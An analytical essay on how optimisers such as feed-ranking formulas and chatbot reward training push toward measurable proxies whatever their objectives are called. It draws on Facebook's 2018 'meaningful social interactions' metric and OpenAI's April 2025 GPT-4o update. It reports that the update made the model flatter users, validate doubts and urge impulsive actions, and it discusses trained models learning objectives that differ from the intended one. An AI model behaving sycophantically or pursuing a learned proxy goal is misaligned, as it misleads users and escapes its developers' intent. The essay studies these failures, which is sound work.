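# Constraining what an optimiser pushes toward, whatever its objective is called

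## What an optimiser is and the four places its objective can sit

An optimiser is any process that repeatedly favours options scoring higher on some measure. One example is a social media feed, where software scores the posts it could show a user and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is another, because each round of training makes the model more likely to give answers that score higher. A third is a company testing two versions of a product and releasing whichever brings more people back, with staff doing much of the work in spreadsheets.

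An optimiser's effects depend on the quantity it scores, the options it has and how strongly it selects among them. None of these has to match the name of its objective, which records what somebody hoped for. A feed's makers may call its objective "wellbeing" or "meaningful interaction", and a chatbot's training may aim at "helpfulness". People who want to limit an optimiser usually start from that name, but anyone who writes a limit, or has to judge whether a company has kept to one, needs a way to describe what the optimiser pushes toward.

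### Six terms and a supermarket shelf

Every Monday, a supermarket manager moves last week's best sellers to eye level and the worst sellers to the floor. This routine is an optimiser. The sign above the shelf, "Healthy choices", is the *label*, the name or description somebody has given to the objective, as opposed to what the routine computes and rewards. (Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" is also a label.) Units sold per week is the *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the manager optimises in place of the shop's actual goal, which might be customers who are glad of what they bought.

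An *attribute* is any measurable property of an output or outcome that optimisation may raise or lower, such as grams of sugar per item on the eye-level shelf. The *effective direction* of the routine is which attributes it raises and lowers, and in what proportion, when the manager applies it. If after half a year the shelf holds far more sugar, slightly cheaper goods and the same amount of fibre, the routine pushes mostly toward sugar and a little toward cheapness, whatever is written on the sign. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly an optimiser shifts outcomes away from what they would be without it. A manager who rearranges the whole shop every night applies much more pressure than one who swaps one product a month.

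The manager never decided to sell more sugar, and the rule doesn't mention it. The shelf gets sweeter because sweet things sell in this shop, and the same rule across town might fill the shelf with bread. An effective direction depends on the options and the people as well as the rule, so even someone who knows the rule exactly may have to look at the shelf to find out what the direction is.

Some of the AI safety literature uses "optimiser" more narrowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. In its example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything; the person who designed it is the optimiser.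 The wider sense is better for writing constraints, because a series of launch decisions can push a product steadily toward daily use even though nobody wrote that objective down, and a limit on effects should apply to those decisions just as it applies to code.

### How ranking formulas and reward models work

Most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user is likely to take on an item: clicks, likes, comments, watch time. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven platforms, and they describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of such predictions. For each post, a machine-learned model estimates the probability p that this user will take each action. The software multiplies every probability by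 a weight w and adds the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. Twitter published a formula of this type in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* says it was the first major social media platform to do so. That March, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that the weights, taken at face value, made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answers worth 75.

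Some invented probabilities show the effect of weights like these. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2 per cent chance of retweeting it and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying. If a retweet counts as one point, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A provocative political post has a 4 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a retweet and 2 per cent of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57. The political post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The formula has no term for provocation, but it favours the provocative post in this example because that post is more likely to get a reply.

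X, Twitter's successor, still uses this design. It released the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*, and a model based on the Grok language model now makes the predictions. The final score is still a weighted combination of them, according to the notes in the code repository, xAI's *X algorithm*. The predicted actions include unwelcome ones such as blocking, muting and reporting an author, which carry negative weights, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking algorithm often adds hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments to the core sum, so the main weights give an auditor only a good first approximation.

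Developers of chatbots commonly use a training step built on a similar idea. People read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human preferences. Given a question and an answer, the reward model outputs a single number. The chatbot then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the way the chatbot answers shifts toward whatever earns a high score. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits the optimisation pressure.

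In this basic form of the procedure, nobody checks whether an answer helped the person who asked. The score predicts what a rater would prefer on reading the answer, so if raters tend to prefer flattery, flattering answers score higher. An outsider can read the weights in a ranking formula, but in a reward model the equivalent information is spread across a very large number of parameters, and the only practical way to learn what the model rewards is to measure it.

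### From the stated purpose to the launch decision

An objective can sit in four places: the stated purpose, the coded formula or reward, the decisions about which version ships, and the objective a trained model has learned. Arguments over what a company "maximises" often go wrong because the parties have different places in mind. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about platforms and distinguish four levels of objective, all within the first three places.

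| Place | Level in Cunningham and colleagues | Typical metrics | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Topline objective (nearest match): a goal for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, quality | Announcements, company goals |
| Decisions on what ships | Holdback objective: a team goal, typically over 6–12 months, measured against users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality | Long-running experiments |
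| Decisions on what ships | Launch objective: the result of an experiment, typically 1–2 weeks long, that informs a release | Change in clicks, impressions, quality | Launch reviews |
| Coded formula or reward | Value function objective: the quantities in the ranking function | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Source code and weights |
| Learned objective | None | None that anyone sets directly | Tests of the trained model |

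The match in the first row is loose, because a stated purpose is a sentence and a topline objective is a number that people have to move. This matters because a company can announce wellbeing as its purpose and give its teams daily active users as their goal without anyone inside feeling that they are lying.

Selection decisions can also conflict with the formula, and with each other. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube demoted videos it judged trashy or too much like a tabloid. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout, a group of users who did not receive the change. A reviewer with two weeks of data and a watch-time target would probably have rejected it. Facebook ran nearly the reverse experiment when it removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Most measures of activity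 were up after a month, impressions by around 0.4 per cent, but after two years the group was less active than other users. A launch rule based on early results and a rule based on two years of data could both be described as "the company maximises activity", yet they would lead the company to choose opposite versions of the product. The outcomes Cunningham and colleagues report for these experiments are watch time and activity, which do not settle whether the users were better off.

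Limiting only the formula therefore leaves a large gap. Platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention, meaning whether users come back, though Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate those weights. If a regulator made a platform delete every retention term from its ranking code, but the engineers kept choosing among candidate formulas by their effect on daily active users, retention would still be an objective of the system as a whole, outside the code that the regulator inspects.

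According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom affect attitude measures such as satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. After two weeks, a launch review will usually find a clear change in clicks and impressions but only noise in wellbeing, so even a team that sincerely cares about wellbeing will tend to choose based on clicks.

### What the trained model has learned

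The fourth place exists only where the optimiser produces another system that makes decisions, as when training produces a chatbot. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser, and its criterion for selecting among possible models, such as a reward model's score, the *base objective*. If the resulting model itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal criterion, they call it a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below", the counterpart of "meta") and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that performed well.

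In their example, a designer trains an agent to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one objective over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects. After training, its actions no longer depend on the base objective. An inspector who finds no fault in the reward code therefore knows which objective shaped the agent, but not which one it now follows.

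They define a third notion, the *behavioural objective*, as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring goals from conduct, would recover. Every system has one, though a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninformative. The term *learned objective* refers to what a trained model in fact pursues, and it covers the mesa-objective if the model has one. A model that carries out no internal search has only a behavioural objective. Auditors who can only watch outputs are always estimating the behavioural objective, so they cannot distinguish the two agents in a world of red doors.

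The 2019 paper is conceptual and the maze is a thought experiment. Its argument also assumes that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and Hubinger and colleagues say openly that they do not know whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. A more general argument leads to the same gap without assuming any search. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attack what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the common belief that training yields a model which satisfies its specified objective. They split the shortfall into a sum:

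shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The first error arises because no finite model can represent every function, the second because the training data are only a sample of the world, and the third because training stops short of the best available solution. None of the three can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

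This proves that a gap exists but not how large it is, since a classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million also fails the assumption. The estimation error deserves more attention than the other two because it can consistently favour one direction. Maier and colleagues describe a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs but comes to associate foliage with insects, so it fails when the background is unusual. Nobody specified this bias toward leaves, and a constraint might have to address biases like it.

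### McDermott's renaming test

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of their programs. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he says that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. He did the same with a program that stored the statement "happiness is a state of mind". After the renaming, the program holds only the statement that happiness is a G1073. *Truly Part of You*, an essay at Read the Sequences, suggests scrambling all the names and seeing whether someone else can work out what they referred to.

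Now suppose a feed's code contains these two lines:

wellbeing_score = 0.5 × p_comment + 0.5 × p_return_tomorrow

final_score = 0.6 × wellbeing_score + 0.4 × p_click

If we rename wellbeing_score to G0034 and substitute the first line into the second, the final score is 0.3 × p_comment + 0.3 × p_return_tomorrow + 0.4 × p_click, which contains only engagement and retention predictions. Someone may still believe that comments and return visits are good for people, but they now have to argue for it. We don't need to rename p_comment or p_click, because those names refer to events that anyone with access to the server log can count.

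A more careful team might compute wellbeing_score by training a model to predict how users would answer a survey question about how they feel. G0034 then has some connection to what people report, but how much depends on which survey is used, who answered it and how good the predictions are. For surveys about individual posts, one platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically correlate at around 0.2 with users' actual answers, although better is possible in certain cases. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, so an optimiser that ranks by such a prediction could be pushing mostly on something other than what users would report.

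Mitchell argues that AI terms meant only as shorthand still mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. The same concern applies to a variable's name, even if everyone on the engineering team knows what the variable contains. It is stronger for constraints, because the people who approve or enforce one may see the variable's name in a document and never see the code. Mitchell also warns about benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", although a model can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A "wellbeing evaluation" therefore needs renaming for the same reason as a wellbeing score.

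The test removes a misleading name that was never evidence, but it provides no evidence about what G0034 does to users. It also can't be applied to a learned objective, which has no variable to rename.

### Goodhart's law and the order of work

Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what people want once they optimise for it. If they optimise hard enough, the measure can keep rising while the thing it was meant to measure falls.

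Feeds offer some evidence of the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis which found that users were more likely than average to rate posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, as "bad for the world". This is only a correlation, and reach has causes other than ranking, but the law would predict trouble among these posts. Maier and colleagues argue that under strong optimisation the severe outcome, in which the proxy and the real goal move in opposite directions, is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their claim about the default is open to doubt, because it rests on their judgement that the conditions for a milder outcome are too narrow for real systems to meet. Even if they are wrong about the default, anyone who measures the direction in which an optimiser pushes should also measure how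 hard it pushes, because a proxy that does little harm under light pressure may do a lot under heavy pressure.

The first step is to list every place where an objective acts on the system, including the launch reviews and, for a trained model, whatever it has learned. The second is to find the effective direction at each place, by computing it if the formula can be inspected and measuring it if not. The third is to write the constraint and check it against the same measurements. Someone who writes the constraint first has to guess which attribute to name, and will probably take the guess from the label. In the supermarket, that would produce a rule against promoting unhealthy food, which the manager could satisfy by pointing at the sign. Someone who had measured the shelf for half a year could instead limit how far the Monday routine may raise the grams of sugar per item at eye level, compared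 with a shelf that nobody rearranged.

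## How rules about labels fail: three cases from products said to serve wellbeing

A label-based rule permits or forbids an objective by its name, its stated purpose or its listed inputs. Examples are "Rank for wellbeing, not for engagement" and "do not optimise for time spent". Companies have announced several such rules for themselves. Three cases help in judging them: Facebook's overhaul of its News Feed in 2018, OpenAI's update of ChatGPT in April 2025, and the statement of aims that OpenAI published that August. In each case, leaked documents, interviews with staff or the company's own post-mortem partly reveal what people inside the company were scoring and choosing.

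### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that get friends and family interacting. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, said in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that it would be more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation. Zuckerberg gave wellbeing as the reason, saying research suggested that passive viewing, notably of video, was not as good for people as interacting with one another. He also presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall.

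The company had a second reason, which it publicised less. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz that drew on internal memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been posting fewer photos and writing less themselves. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why", although they came to suspect that professional video was part of the problem. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

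On an earnings call at the end of January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that there was a business case, arguing that people who care about something are willing to see ads to experience it (Fortune, 2018). A company can want both healthier users and more active ones, so the business motive doesn't prove that the concern for wellbeing was insincere. But a rise in comments would have satisfied both of these quite different aims.

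Facebook measured the success of the change with a point system:

| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook called the total "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and organised the feed to maximise it.

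In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain about the success of one of his own company's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments would be worth 480,000 points before multipliers, as much as 480,000 likes. The points depend on what people did and how they are connected, so an argument between two cousins earns as much as a friendly exchange of the same length. If we apply McDermott's renaming test and call the total G0034, it is just a weighted count of comments, messages, reshares, reactions and likes, which is engagement. The multipliers fit the original name best, because they at least distinguish friends from strangers.

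Time spent on Facebook fell, as the company had predicted. (Zuckerberg's figure of 50 million fewer hours a day mostly reflects earlier changes, since it comes from the January 2018 earnings release, as Nieman Lab reported at the time.) Tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily active people. Users also benefited, according to one memo, because content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to them than material from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down. Internal researchers blamed the heavy weight on reshares, among which they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the harms outweighed the benefits, but this is a judgement,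 because nobody measured both on a common scale. They also report no comparison group for the surveys.

The people who made posts also adapted. Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works", and similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. None of these witnesses is neutral. A party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own nastiness, and BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. The firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is even weaker evidence because it covers the 15 months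 after the clashes over Catalan separatism. The parties' explanation is nonetheless plausible and doesn't require bad intent at Facebook. A media team that tracks which posts spread and makes more of them is itself optimising, and Facebook's ranking helps determine which posts spread.

Facebook's staff tried several repairs, with mixed results. Its ranking algorithm had counted an "angry" reaction as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, which criticised a Washington Post story that dwelt on anger, pointed out that "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight. One employee had asked whether the weighting would bring more controversial posts into the feed. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook set the angry weight to zero, users saw less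 misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't change, according to Nieman Lab's 2021 summary of the Post's reporting. Demoting posts worked less well. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

A Facebook component called "downstream MSI" promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests found that reducing it for civic and health topics also reduced false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she wrote to colleagues afterwards that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, a metric named after meaningful interaction, had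 become a reason to keep a feature that Facebook's own tests had linked to false content.

When the documents came out, a Facebook spokesperson defended the change by saying its goal "is in the name", according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The spokesperson added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that research found meaningful engagement with friends and family to be better for wellbeing than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team for that reason. The company is right that a ranking change did not create the world's divisions. But the claim in the internal memos is narrower, that the new formula gave angry material more reach, and the name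 of the goal does not address it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's case differs because its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the expense of honest help. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

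OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this came about. The company trains a model on several reward signals at once, covering whether its answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined candidate improvements that made better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

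Changes that each pass review alone can fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal lowers an answer's score by 1.0 for each unit of flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.4 back. With any one change, a unit of flattery still lowers the score by 0.6, so training discourages it. With all three, it raises the score by 0.2, so training encourages it. A reviewer who asks only whether each change on its own makes training reward flattery will approve all three. Measuring the penalty would show that each change reduces it from 1.0 to 0.6, which might prompt the reviewer to check their combined effect.

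Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version, also looked good. These tests record thumbs up and down, preferences between answers side by side, and usage patterns.
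- Internal experts who spend time talking to each model gave the only warning. Some of them said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

OpenAI launched because users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong call.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail about the users' signals. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return each day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had thought HH seemed off, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss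 sycophancy. This differs slightly from OpenAI's account, in which nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the experts' judgement.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. A constraint that forbade only an increase in flattery over the previous version would have allowed OpenAI to restore GG.

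OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment checks, gave spot checks more weight and planned an optional early test phase for willing users. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. That may well be an improvement, but long-term satisfaction also has to be measured, and the obvious measure is how often people come back, because the company already collects that data.

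### What a watched metric can tell an outsider

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI wrote that it also pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, because it takes return visits as a sign that the chatbot is "useful enough to come back to".

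OpenAI disclaims two engagement measures and acknowledges a third, retention. "Pay attention to" could describe several arrangements. Managers might look at a chart once a month and do nothing about it, or they might investigate when return rates fall. They might use return rates to choose between two versions in a launch review, or engineers might build them into the reward. An outsider can infer from the wording that OpenAI measures return rates and takes a rise as good news, but cannot tell which of these arrangements is in place, let alone whether a trained model has learned to seek return visits.

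Whether a company is watching a number or optimising it also depends on how people use the number. If a company would have released a different version had the return rate come out differently, then the return rate is part of what it selects for, whether or not anyone calls it a target. An auditor should therefore ask for records of past choices before asking for a list of targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates had become an important measure by the April launch and that HH did well on them, and OpenAI says that it launched on the strength of the user signals. Neither account shows how much the return rate counted in the decision.

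OpenAI has a respectable reason for tracking return visits. People abandon useless tools, and a company that depends on subscriptions needs its product to be worth paying for next month. Counting return visits, unlike counting minutes, doesn't penalise a chatbot for solving a problem quickly. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them or that they have come to depend on. One version, HH, had a higher daily return rate and a fault serious enough that OpenAI withdrew it.

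The training of GPT-4o as a whole provides further evidence. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that training on users' one-click feedback had significantly boosted engagement on internal dashboards of daily active users. One person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. A blog post by ziyunli with the same title quotes a further passage from the Journal, which says that prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that is right, people came back more to a model that was hardly more capable. The model might still have been more useful to them, because science tests don't measure the value of a clear and friendly manner. The return rate alone can't show whether people came back for that or for flattery.

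Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that frequent use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it is a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit.

OpenAI has made narrower promises since. In January 2026, when it announced that it would test advertising, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" but did not mention return rates. That March, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment about the company's intentions, which was to optimise model responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment depends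 almost entirely on the word "non-beneficial", because a team that believes its product does people good can regard nearly all time spent on it as beneficial. The phrase also doesn't cover daily visits, since a visit is not time on site.

Reporting on internal targets goes further than any of the public statements. In October 2025, two months after the August statement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December, Schechner and colleagues report, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an essay carried by DT Next that the company reportedly already optimises for daily active users. She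 is referring to earlier reports, so her essay shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

The memo set a number and a deadline, so OpenAI had a target and was not just paying attention to a metric. But the target was for the company, which could reach it with a cheaper plan, a faster app or a better model, without ever training on return visits. The target did give the people deciding what to release that autumn a reason to prefer versions that brought users back.

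The same caution applies to Facebook. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, note that Zuckerberg has denied before Congress that increasing time spent was ever the goal, while the company's filings warned investors that falling engagement could seriously harm revenue. They treat the filings as contradicting the denial, but a firm can depend on a quantity without using it to rank posts. The 2018 results are better evidence. Time spent fell and daily active use mostly rose, so Facebook could truthfully say that it had given up time on the site while a measure it valued more improved.

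### Four ways around a rule about names

The simplest failure is *renaming*. Suppose a regulator in 2018 had told Facebook to rank for meaningful interaction and not for engagement. Facebook could have complied with the formula it was already using, since "meaningful" was its name for 30 points per comment. The formula also changed while its name stayed the same. Cameron and colleagues list internal documents about planned changes to the MSI metric in 2020, filtering bullying and engagement bait out of it, and whether comments consisting of a sticker should count for less. Some of these changes were probably improvements, but a rule that permitted "MSI" would have permitted every version, including the first.

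A more careful rule lists the forbidden inputs, and it usually fails through the *substitution of a correlated input*. People who forbid time spent are normally worried about something else, such as dependence on the product. Suppose that across candidate versions of a chatbot, return visits correlate at 0.5 with dependence. If the relation is roughly linear, a version chosen for being two standard deviations above average on return visits will be, on average, 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average on dependence. This can happen without any change in time spent. The 0.5 is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real correlation, but the August statement allows this substitution because it names time and clicks and keeps retention.

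Rules about inputs sometimes work. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, it removed one listed input, and the feed got better without any loss of activity. Angry users could have promoted the same posts by commenting instead, but evidently they didn't do so enough to cancel the gain. Even then, Facebook knew the rule had worked only because its data scientists looked at its effect on what users saw.

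In other cases the *pressure moves to a place the rule does not cover*. A rule confined to the reward code would not have covered the A/B tests that favoured HH. OpenAI's March 2026 commitment is similarly limited. It concerns the optimisation of model responses, while a goal for daily active users affects the whole product, including notifications, prices and which model ships. At Facebook, Zuckerberg applied his condition on MSI in the launch decision, so someone reading the ranking code would not have found it. Some of the optimisation moved outside the company, to the Polish party's media team, which supplied the feed with angrier posts to rank. No rule about Facebook's own objectives applied to that team.

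The fourth way such a rule can fail doesn't require anyone to evade it. Harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole, as they apparently did in the April update. A rule that approves reward signals one by one would have allowed user feedback, memory and fresher data, since each sounds like something a helpful assistant should have. Testing each part separately for flattery would be better than approving its name, but all three parts in the invented example above pass that test too. Only a test of the combined model for flattery would have caught the problem, and OpenAI's deployment checks did not include one.

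These failures can occur together, and bad faith makes all of them easier. But the evidence from OpenAI in April suggests mostly ordinary product work under time pressure, where several people were uneasy but a set of numbers looked favourable.

### What a stated purpose is good for

The best defence of labels is that they let other people say a system has gone wrong. In its March 2026 post on the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The April episode supports this. Many users liked the flattering model, and a company with no written position could have called the flattery a matter of taste. Because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI had to call it a failure. Peretti's 2018 complaint that MSI ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" likewise depended on Facebook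 having claimed that it did.

Labels also guide staff. OpenAI describes the Spec as a shared vocabulary for people in research, product, safety, policy and legal work, and anyone at the company can propose changes to it. At Facebook, a team would ask whether a sticker is a meaningful comment only if the name of its metric implied that comments should be meaningful. A published purpose also records intent, which matters for blame. If a developer promises not to chase return visits and its memos then set a target for them, reporters and courts can compare the two documents, and the developer has more to explain than one who promised nothing.

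A stronger argument against rules about effects is that someone has to name the attribute to be limited in advance, and the harmful attribute may be one nobody thought to measure. A broad purpose such as "help the user" also covers harms nobody has listed. The experts who tested the April update had, in OpenAI's words, "internalized the Model Spec", and they noticed something was off even though every formal measurement looked good. A rule limited to the attributes OpenAI was then measuring would have let the update through.

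This is a good reason to keep stated purposes, but it doesn't make them sufficient. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec: training may lag behind the document, may teach behaviour that contradicts it, cannot cover every situation and may generalise in ways nobody intended. It has published scenario tests alongside the Spec to find such gaps, which is the right way to use a label, as a source of things to measure. In April the testers understood the purpose correctly, but their judgement wasn't expressed as a number and couldn't stop a launch, whereas the A/B results were numerical and could.

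## Working out which way an optimiser pushes, and how hard

A sample of a system's outputs is often enough to calculate which way optimisation will move a worrying attribute, such as flattery, and how fast. The calculation is the covariance, across the outputs, between that attribute and the score the optimiser uses. OpenAI's uneasy testers lacked this kind of number in April 2025.

### The covariance formula

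Suppose a chatbot gives reply y with probability p₀(y) before optimisation, and the proxy objective gives that reply a score s(y). Optimisation at strength L multiplies each probability by exp(L × s(y)), then divides by a constant Z(L) so that the probabilities still add up to one:

p_L(y) = p₀(y) × exp(L × s(y)) / Z(L)

At L = 0 the probabilities of the replies stay the same, and as L grows, high-scoring replies take up more of the probability. The same distribution is the exact solution to training a chatbot against a reward model with a penalty of 1/L times the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence, explained below, measures how far the model has drifted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this distribution to analyse such training, though real training algorithms only approximate it.

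Now raise L by a tiny amount. Differentiating the formula shows that each probability changes at the rate

dp_L(y)/dL = p_L(y) × (s(y) − s̄)

where s̄ is the current average score. Replies that score above the average gain share and the others lose it. The mean of any attribute a(y) is the sum of p_L(y) × a(y) over all replies, so it changes at the rate

d(mean of a)/dL = Σ p_L(y) × a(y) × (s(y) − s̄) = cov_L(a, s)

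This is the covariance of the attribute with the proxy, which equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The subscript L indicates that the covariance must be computed over the current mix of replies, not the original one. The calculation doesn't use the names of the proxy or the attribute.

If the attribute is the proxy itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the score, which is never negative. This kind of optimisation therefore raises the proxy whatever happens to everything else, so a rising score is not evidence that the proxy was well chosen.

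Evolutionary biologists have long used the same identity. George Price published it in 1970, a few years after the geneticist Alan Robertson had derived the covariance part. With w for an organism's fitness and z for a trait, *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives it as

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

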